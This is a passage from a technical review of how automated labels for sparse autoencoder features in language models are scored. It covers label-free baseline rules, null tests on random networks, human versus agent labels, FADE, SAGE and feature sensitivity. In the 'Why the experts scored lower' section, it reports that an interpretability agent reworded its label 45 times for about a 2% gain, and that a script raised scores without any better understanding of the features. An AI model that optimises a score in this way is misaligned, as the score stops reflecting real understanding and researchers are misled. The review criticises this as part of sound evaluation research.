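Chen also checked one published ranking of SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. The counting rule does slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed it would have narrowed this gap. When Chen rescored both SAEs with Llama, removing the cues changed the gap by only 0.004. But even before that change, Llama's scores were lower for the larger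 SAE, by an amount that could be chance, so the check didn't reproduce the published ranking.

In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the average detection score for Pythia-160M was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four text collections, even though the scores and rankings of individual features were unstable.

### When a score is evidence about a label

For a cleaner test of whether scorers use the label, Chen ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cut out new passages with the peak at a random position, along with some random passages. Predicting the middle token scored 0.003 on these, so the position cue was gone. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled so that each feature got another feature's label. The passages and the scorer were the same both times, so the difference must come from the labels.

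Shuffling the labels can also show that a scorer isn't using them. Chen tried two small open models of the same general type as Jev on OpenAI's neurons. Both scored about zero, and neither did clearly better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones.

By Chen's standard, a score is evidence about a label if it beats both the best rule that doesn't use the label, tested on the same items, and the same scorer's result with shuffled labels. The table applies this standard to several of the results. The two fuzzing rows give balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5), and the other rows give correlations (chance is 0).

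| Test items | Scorer | Correct label | Shuffled label | Best rule without the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored GPT-2 fuzzing runs | Stored scorers | 0.838 | – | 0.979 |
| The same passages with matched marks | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | – | 0.50 (marks only) |
| OpenAI's neurons | GPT-4 | 0.160 | – | 0.288 |
| OpenAI's neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.288 |
| New GPT-2 passages | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.171 |
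| New GPT-2 passages | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.171 |

Jev's result on OpenAI's neurons shows why both comparisons are needed. Jev clearly used the labels, but a rule can score higher by telling the passages apart, so Jev's score alone can't show that the labels helped it find the right tokens. On the new passages, Jev beats both comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B also used the labels there, but its lead over the best rule is doubtful, since it was ahead on only 25 of the 49 features. That rule is hard to beat because it uses the true activations to find the best position for each feature.

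A score that passes both comparisons can still belong to a poor label, because a shuffled label is usually wrong in every respect and easy to beat. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes a harder check, which makes a correct label too broad and tests whether its score falls. In one version, the broader label still covers everything that activates the neuron but is right only half the time. As with the label "the word 'stop'", random passages would hardly reveal this. If a feature is active in one passage in 1,000 and its label fits two, the balanced accuracy is

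$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{998}{999}\right) \approx 0.9995$$

The fuzzing results also depend on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia's records do not include them. The reconstruction is probably right, because when Chen ran the scoring code on 2,030 stored runs, it put the passages in the stored order every time. That order depends on $n$, and with $n$ off by one, the code reproduced it in only 18% of runs. The exact version of the code that Neuronpedia used to make the scores is still unknown. Jev is harder to check, because TypeSafe AI hasn't disclosed how it works or what it was trained on. Its training data could include OpenAI's neuron labels.

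Chen recommends four checks for researchers who publish scores of this kind:

- Report the best explanation-free rule's score on the same items.
- Cut passages so that the peak is at a random position, and include the special token that marks the start of a text when running the model.
- Draw the marks on negatives from the same distribution as the marks on positives.
- Report how much of a simulation score comes from differences within passages.

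Leaving out the start token can ruin the data. When Chen recomputed activations for the stored passages, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the start token and 0.08 without it. GPT-2 small processes the first token of a text unusually, and without the start token, an ordinary word took that position and received most of the SAE's activation.

The fourth check can change how we interpret a comparison between scorers. Jev's average on OpenAI's neurons was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, but 0.027 of that difference came from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens within them.

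## High scores for features from random networks

Chen's rules show how well a scorer could do without a label. In another kind of test, a null test, researchers repeat the whole procedure, including the labeling, with an untrained model as the null. If a high score is a sign that an SAE has found something a language model learned, scores should fall on the untrained model, which has learned nothing.

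*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had not corrected for the many comparisons involved in a scan, some of which will look significant by chance.

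The paper lists similar results in AI and adds a small experiment of its own. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights, then trains a simple classifier on the activations to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The classifier does better than guessing. It can do so even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment, because the activations still depend on the words in the sentence.

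### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a null test on feature labels. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a fully random copy, whose weights have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
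- a random copy that keeps the trained embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back
- the "step 0" model, as it was before any training
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's vector every time the token occurs

The fully random copy and the step-0 model have learned nothing about language. The copy with trained embeddings keeps some of what the original model learned, because training gives related words similar vectors. In the noise control, a word such as "vegetables" has a different vector each time it appears, so no label should be able to predict when a feature is active.

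The team drew 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. Each score is again the probability that the judge ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. On small models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew, so the paper's title fits the larger models best.

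The paper also prints individual features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, two chosen at random from every fourth layer. Their averages give a rough idea of the pattern:

| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
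| Fully random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure is an average of only eight features, so small differences mean little. In the later layers, though, the random networks' features scored higher than the trained network's. At layer 24 of the fully random copy, one feature was active only on the word "vegetables". Llama's label named the word and scored 0.96. A feature at layer 28 of the trained model looks more interesting, but it was harder to label. It was active in mentions of the company Procter & Gamble. Llama's label described it as short fragments of words and scored 0.71.

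The noise control's near-chance scores are also some further evidence that Llama wasn't getting its answers by counting marks.

### Measuring how far a feature depends on single tokens

Heap and colleagues had expected random networks to yield simpler features, and they used token entropy to check. For each feature they took the top-activating examples and worked out $p_t$, the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

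$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of zero. One that is equally active on "carrots", "peas", "leeks" and "beans" has an entropy of $\log 4$, and the value keeps rising as the activation spreads over more tokens. (The printed values appear to be rescaled, since even features with widely scattered activity stay below 1.)

This measure did separate trained models from random ones. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

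The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. Heap and colleagues found the clearest difference between the trained and random networks when they plotted entropy against the fuzzing score. In the random networks, features that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained network had a group of such features whose labels predicted their activity well.

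A feature can have low entropy and still reflect something the model learned. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "bank", in stories about money but not in stories about rivers, would have zero entropy, but the model would need to use the context to compute it. Heap and colleagues present the measure as preliminary and not as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Why a random network has features that a model can label

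Even in a fully random network, a given token always starts from the same vector. The random layers then mix the vectors, but mixing does not have to destroy the differences between them. Heap and colleagues make this point with a simple calculation. If an activation is a sum of feature directions $D$ with strengths $\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W(D\mathbf{z}) = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

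The directions change but the strengths do not. In the earlier example of a contract for Star Wars toys, the activation was (2.6, 0.8), made of Star Wars at strength 2 and contracts at strength 1. Take an arbitrary matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1). The Star Wars direction becomes (1, 2), the contract direction becomes (−0.2, 2), and the activation becomes

$$2\,(1,\,2) + 1\,(-0.2,\,2) = (1.8,\;6)$$

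An SAE trained on the new activations could in principle find the same two features at the same strengths, even though the matrix contains no information about films or contracts.

A real network also has steps that are not simple multiplications. In the team's experiments with small random networks, these steps seemed to make the activations sparser than the inputs, which would also help an SAE. The paper does not establish which of the two effects matters more in language models.

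Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of one-layer models found that label scores did distinguish trained transformers from random ones, which fits their own finding of a wider gap for small models. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their explanation is that each word is rare in text and carries meaning by itself, so a network that merely passes words along will already seem to have meaningful features. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything so simple in the input.

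One could also reply that an SAE that finds token detectors in a random network has described it correctly, because the network computes a scrambled copy of its input. The paper acknowledges this possibility and does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of partly random ones:

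- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each feature are random and fixed, and only the activation threshold and the decoder can learn.

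For the label test, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating passages, then used it to judge 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature. Average accuracy over 200 features was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the random baselines. This is the result for the soft-frozen baseline, which is given as 0.88 in the main text.

This near-match is less surprising than it sounds. The paper calculates that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions lying within the limit of a given true direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a direction can obey the limit and still be partly learned. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE is free to choose

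$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every other direction, so $\mathbf{u}$ can be close to whatever direction training favours. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which is all the label has to predict.

The comparison with the frozen encoder is therefore the stricter test of labels, and the ordinary SAE clearly did better. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, so their average could not have exceeded 0.79 even if all of those had scored 1. Some random patterns get good labels, much as some random directions in BERT looked meaningful to Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators. But the labels for most random patterns fail when a judge has to use them to sort new passages, including weakly activating ones.

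The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is small but appears to be larger than the noise in the score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar label test five times on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and found a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. This threshold is only a rough guide here, because the SAE and the test were not identical to those in the comparison. However, when Chanin trained four closely related variants of one SAE design three times each, chance differences between training runs and checkpoints affected the label score more than the choice of variant did.

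Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether changing feature values could change what a model does. They took a sentence about Paris, replaced some of its feature values with those from a sentence about Tokyo, and checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan but kept French as its language. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. The version with a fully frozen decoder scored about 0.55, and the one with a fully frozen encoder about 0.64. The method learns which set of features to swap, so a good score doesn't show that any one feature has the effect its label suggests.

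Rare features only partly explain why three of four SAE designs recovered just 7 to 9% of the true directions in the team's artificial data. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the BatchTopK design recovered just three of them while still explaining about 67% of the variance, whereas TopK recovered nearly all. On Gemma's activations, however, partly random versions of TopK were again competitive with the ordinary one. The artificial data contain no text, so nobody can label their features, and the test can't show whether wrong directions would get high label scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

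### True labels without learned concepts

The label for the random network's "vegetables" feature is true as an activation claim but false as a concept claim. The feature is active on that word, and someone using the label could predict its activity well. But the network has never learned anything about food, and its starting vectors for "vegetables" and "carrots" are no more alike than those for any other two words.

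So the null tests don't show that labels on Neuronpedia are wrong. They undercut the step from a high score to a learned concept. How much a score should change a researcher's mind depends on how often features of each kind get one:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{not learned})}$$

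Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of features that reflect learning get a high score, and so do 60% of features that merely register a token. A high score then doesn't change the odds that a feature is one kind rather than the other. If only 5% of features made of noise get a high score, a high score raises the odds that a feature isn't noise twelvefold. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a feature responds to something regular in the text, but poor evidence that the model had to learn it.

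Even a label with a high score may not describe what activates the feature. Llama labelled one feature of the fully random network "polite expressions of gratitude", and the label scored 0.946. In all five passages that the paper prints for this feature, the active token is "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Perhaps the explainer was given other passages, in which case the label misses part of what activates the feature. Or the scorer may have relied on the repeated marked token, which would let it do well with a wrong label.

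To support the stronger claim, researchers can report how a null scores on the same measure. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, compares each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. It counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these nulls. The paper rejects the simpler option of shuffling a concept's values across positions. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that even untrained networks have, so every concept passes. Shuffled labels are too weak a baseline for a similar reason.

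The choice of null also determines what a comparison can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using fully random models, partly trained models, and models with only one block of layers re-randomised. For example, a random copy that keeps the trained embeddings can show whether a feature needs anything beyond them. One set of null scores can serve a whole SAE, so each label doesn't need a new test. Heap and colleagues needed about an hour on a single GPU for each version of Pythia-160M, and about 70 hours for each version of the largest model.

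## How often labels are wrong: checks by people, agents and tests

A null test can show how little a high score proves, but finding the wrong labels in a database requires checking them one at a time. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe using Delphi, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, to label the first 50 features in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed when checked.

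### Fifty labels checked by hand

A label passed only if it met five criteria. It had to account for most of the feature's activations, take up no more than two short sentences, hold up on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear limits, and mention the feature's effect on the model's output if there was an obvious one. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the failures into four kinds:

| Kind of failure | Labels | Example |
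|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: a long list of tokens that misses a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Leaves out the effect on the output | 7 | Feature 11: describes the input, though the feature anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words about days and time ranges, where 14 would do |

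The 38% is the share of labels that failed at least one item on a demanding checklist, so it isn't an error rate. The three unreadable labels were technically correct, and only two labels (4%) counted as factually wrong. One of those two named the word "on" as the trigger for a feature that responds to nouns about television. The label for feature 36 is a borderline case, because tokens ending in "u" usually are short substrings, so the label could equally count as too broad.

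An overly broad label is also false under the strict reading Huang and colleagues used, because it predicts activity on text where the feature is inactive. Counting the seven labels of the wrong breadth along with the two wrong ones gives 9 of 50, or 18%. Also counting those that leave out an effect gives 16, or 32%. Which rate matters depends on the label's use. A researcher choosing a feature to steer needs to know its effect, while one looking for passages on a topic may not.

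Labels that are too broad or too narrow are easy to find on public pages. For feature 15165 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia shows a label from GPT-4o mini about failures or shortcomings "in actions or responsibilities", and two much narrower labels from Gemini models that both read "failed to".

Fifty labels are also too few to give a precise rate. For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 26% to 52% for labels that fail the checklist and about 1% to 13% for labels that are factually wrong. But these labels were for the first 50 features in the SAE's list, and Parkhamchuk and Payne made the labels themselves, so the rates may not hold for other features or for the labels stored on Neuronpedia.

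The checklist doesn't cover whether a label fits other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) points out that a single explanation can describe many features. If thirty features were all labelled "legal language", each label might be accurate, but a researcher couldn't tell from the labels which feature responds to contracts.

### Human experts, an agent and Delphi

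To repair these failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments. It can read examples from the full range of activation strengths, write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, and steer the model being studied. In one case it used sentences about music videos to test whether a feature detected the word "video". This test showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling all of this SAE's roughly 16,000 features would cost about $6,000 to $27,000.

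The team also had interpretability researchers write labels using Neuronpedia, where they could test features on new text and steer them. Delphi's scoring methods then compared the labels on 27 features:

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
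| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages. The experts' average was 14 to 16 points lower than the other two, which is still a large gap given that the experts had more evidence than Delphi's explainer.

Feature 1 is the clearest example. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

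The longer label should have done about as well, because every passage containing "so far" fits both. Take the scores as balanced accuracies and suppose that the scorer made no mistakes on inactive passages. The shares of active passages it accepted would then be

$$2(0.975) - 1 = 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(0.59) - 1 = 0.18$$

With the human label, the scorer could at one extreme have rejected more than four-fifths of the active passages, although nearly all of them probably contained a phrase that the label names. At the other extreme, it could have accepted every active passage and about 82% of the inactive ones, although few random passages contain any of the three phrases. Even if the experts were wrong about "to date", the phrase is too rare to explain the drop. The most likely cause is that the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to apply the longer label.

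### Why the experts scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scorer penalises the qualities they asked the experts for, such as edge cases and precise limits. Feature 1 supports this, as does the comparison in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, where human labels nearly tied with machine labels on detection and fuzzing. People can evidently write labels that score well, so the instructions given to these experts may explain the gap. Scoring the same labels with a stronger model would show how much of the gap comes from using Haiku as the scorer.

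The human label for feature 11 is that it anticipates a word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's label. An accurate statement about the next word adds little to a detection score.

Some of the human labels may have been worse than their authors thought. The experts' label for feature 7, grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A scorer that couldn't make sense of a label should get about 50%. Scores this much lower mean that the scorer tended to accept the wrong passages, so the label was misleading, at least for Haiku. The post reports that the label was accurate in manual testing, but people who test their own label choose the test sentences and can easily overlook text that would refute it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns more generally that the human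 explanations used as a standard can be subjective or incomplete.

A fairer comparison would give both labels to people who hadn't written either and ask them to predict the feature's activity. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search model, used this kind of test on its own labels. Five medical experts each read 30 passages, each paired with one feature's label, and rated how likely the feature was to be active. Their averaged ratings were right on 27 of the 30, with three misses and no false alarms. The researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result shows that specialists can use good labels but is weak evidence about typical ones.

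Asking people whether a label seems plausible is easier but less informative. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated an agent's interpretations of 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. One researcher's ratings matched the automatic pass or fail result for 38 features, and the other's matched for 37. But a label can seem plausible to both a person and a model and still fail on new text, as "song titles" would have for BERT's neuron 221.

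Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no short, true description, which would limit how high any method could score. They grouped the 27 features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for features with at least half their activation on one token, and 76.7% for features with less than a tenth on any one token. Features that respond to many different tokens therefore seem harder to describe, although each of these two groups contained only five features.

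However, a ceiling can't explain why the experts did worse than Delphi. On features dominated by one token, which should be the easiest to describe, the experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%. The gap was slightly smaller on the most diffuse features, where the experts averaged 59.5% and Delphi 76.2%. A better explanation would be that some human labels were wrong or that the scorer couldn't apply them.

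Evidence also suggests that some hard features only need more investigation. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents that tested and revised their labels predicted the activity of difficult SAE features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to be active on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could run similar experiments but often didn't use the results. On feature 7, it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times for a gain of about 2%. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result scored higher than both the agent and Delphi, which suggests that a label's score can improve without any better understanding of the feature.

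### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each label in four ways, because a single average can't show whether a label is too broad, too vague or missing information about the output.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to write new text from. A language model writes passages that fit the label, and the software compares the feature's activations on them with those on random natural passages. If $a_c$ is the activation on a passage written from the label and $a_n$ the activation on a random one, then

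$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Ties have to count as half a win. If they counted as full wins, a label whose passages never activate the feature would get a perfect score. Suppose 30% of the new passages activate an SAE feature and none of the random ones do. A new passage then beats a random one 30% of the time and ties with it 70% of the time, so $P$ is 0.65 and clarity is 0.30. For a feature that is rarely active, clarity is roughly the share of new passages that activate it.

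Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text only. The software picks passages at different activation levels, and a model rates whether the label's concept is absent, partly present or clearly present in each. The software then discards the partial cases and checks whether the feature is more active on passages that contain the concept.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether anything else activates the feature strongly. It ranks the passages by activation and computes average precision:

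$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ passages that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that appear in the top $j$. If a sample's two concept passages rank first and fourth, purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/4 = 0.75. If they rank first and second, purity is 1.

Faithfulness concerns the effect on the output. The software changes the feature's activation by various factors, has the model continue random passages, and finds the factor that makes the concept appear most often:

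$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\;0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest share of continuations that contain the concept and $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off. An increase from 2% to 20% gives 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18.

The measures can disagree in useful ways. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will probably write about clothing. Its responsiveness and purity were high because the label was still close to what activated the feature in natural text. Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity.

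Puri and colleagues applied FADE to the Neuronpedia labels for two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and to new labels of their own. They drew 1,000 features at random for each experiment:

| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
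| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The Neuronpedia labels worked better for matching natural text to a feature than for writing new text that activated it. This may be because the labels name roughly the right topic but omit a condition, such as the word "under" before "belt". Labels were also less clear for the larger SAE, perhaps because its features are more specialised and so harder to describe exactly.

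The new labels scored higher on every measure except faithfulness, which suggests that part of the problem is how the older labels were made rather than the features themselves. But the comparison favours the new labels, because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve their prompts and tuned their method on this layer.

FADE's results were also less favorable to SAEs than those of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, whose scorer predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons. Puri and colleagues' labels for Gemma's neurons had an average clarity of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for labels of SAE features. The SAE features had higher purity, so they seemed to respond to fewer unrelated things, but it was harder to write text that activated them.

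In another experiment, the team examined neuron labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that already had simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly clearer and more responsive than the average label, and their purity was lower. Choosing labels by simulation score would therefore have favoured some that describe only part of what activates the neuron.

FADE's ratings come from a language model, usually GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o on 93% of passages where GPT-4o rated the concept absent, but on only 45% of those where it rated the concept partly present. Discarding the partial cases makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes many of the passages needed to find exactly where a label stops being true.

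### Looking for text that refutes the label

A label that predicts a feature's activity on existing passages can still predict it poorly on new ones. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SAGE* with ten random features from each of four layers in three models. GPT-5 wrote labels using Neuronpedia's method, and a model then wrote new sentences from each label. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the feature's strongest example did.

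Success rates averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 across the twelve layers. The same labels had an average simulation score of 0.64. The success threshold is strict, and some of the failed sentences may have activated the feature weakly. Still, test prompts written from these labels would often have failed to activate the feature strongly.

One label for a Qwen3-4B feature described English negative contractions with "n't". When Han and colleagues' agent tried "won't" and "don't", the feature was inactive, and further tests narrowed the label to "can't". The agent writes several possible labels, tests each on new text, and revises or rejects those that fail. Its labels raised the average success rate to 0.59 and, by a smaller amount, the simulation score to 0.71. The larger gain came on a test very similar to the agent's own procedure, which revises labels until its test sentences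 activate the feature.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search existing sentences for ones that resemble the activating sentences but don't activate the feature. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the search could find "the bus stop is closed", which refutes the label "the word 'stop'".

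Ma and colleagues also replace the single-phrase label with a structured format, whose separate components can describe features that respond to more than one thing. They refine the label over several rounds with a tree-structured procedure that can explore multiple lines of revision. They found that both the format and the tree improved the labels, and that the closer negatives revealed biases in existing methods that easier tests had missed.

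Counterexamples matter most for labels that make large claims. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* searches for counterexamples to the claim that particular features detect reasoning. In one test, paraphrasing the reasoning texts that most activate a feature sometimes suppresses it. If the feature detected reasoning, a change of wording shouldn't matter so much. The paper concludes that, in the settings it studied, sparse autoencoders can favour simpler patterns that merely accompany reasoning. So the label "step-by-step reasoning" could predict a feature's activity well on ordinary text even if the feature responds only to words such as "therefore" that usually appear alongside reasoning.

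### Features that miss similar text

When a feature stays inactive on text that fits its label, the problem may be the feature rather than the label. To separate the two possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using their labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activate a feature and asked for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

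The study tested features from an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and most of those tested had good sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Parkhamchuk and Payne misreport this study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

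With only ten texts per feature, some low results will be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 of them would still be active on five or fewer texts. The expected number active on two or fewer would be only about 0.1, so the 23 worst cases are almost certainly not due to chance.

The new texts could also have been poor imitations. To check, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

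One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a more specialised algebra feature is active instead, which lets the SAE rebuild the activation with fewer features. The label "mathematics" would be wrong about algebra, and an accurate label would be something like "mathematics, except where another feature covers it". Such cases support Parkhamchuk and Payne's suspicion that some features have no short, true description. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

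In the team's early trials, giving the writing model a machine-written label along with the examples made its texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought this happened because the labels were too general.

These results apply mainly to common features with short triggers. The team excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating on shortened versions of their examples. For the SAE with a million features, these filters removed 79% of the sample. Rare features and those that depend on long contexts could have higher or lower sensitivity.

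### Strong and weak examples

Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest examples of a feature often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of all activations, are much noisier.

An experiment on 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B shows how much a label's score can depend on the choice of test examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from each feature's top five examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them on the sixth to fifteenth, mixed with passages that activated other features. A second method gave the label-writing model a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations instead of the examples. Labels from both methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

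Feature 62551 had a label about Redbubble, a website that prints and sells designs. Its top three examples mention Redbubble, so the label would have passed a test that used only those. The fourth resembles a honey shop's question-and-answer page, the seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is an article about the Indian bandit Veerappan. The other method's label, about online product listings and selling guides, covers the honey shop but not the software note or the Veerappan article.

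The experiment's author later called this split between labelling and test examples inadequate, because labels made from the very top examples often miss the weaker ones. The criticism is fair, but the split probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the sixth to fifteenth examples are still among the feature's strongest. In EleutherAI's tests, labels made from the strongest examples also had a median fuzzing score of 0.73 across the whole activation range, far above chance. Five examples may have been too few, or this SAE may have unusually messy features. The author also considered that the scoring tests might be at fault.

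A better split uses the same range of activation strengths for labelling and testing, but different texts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes the labels is given up to ten of a feature's top examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The test passages come from separate articles and cover the same four quarters. Some of the negative examples activate a different feature with a similar direction, so an overly broad label is less likely to pass. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's.

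## Labels that miss what a feature does to the output

Better examples can make a label describe the text that activates a feature more accurately, but the label may still leave out what the feature makes the model do next. The transcoder feature that Neuronpedia later labelled "say 8" had this problem under its first label, "citation numbers". Lin reports that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using OpenAI's method, found only the general pattern. That method gives the explainer whole passages, which probably included the "8" after each peak of activity, but it directs the explainer's attention to the tokens where the feature is active.

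Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are output-centric, meaning that they are better described by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

### Writing a "say" label

Lin's method, np_max-act-logits, makes the token after each peak harder to miss:

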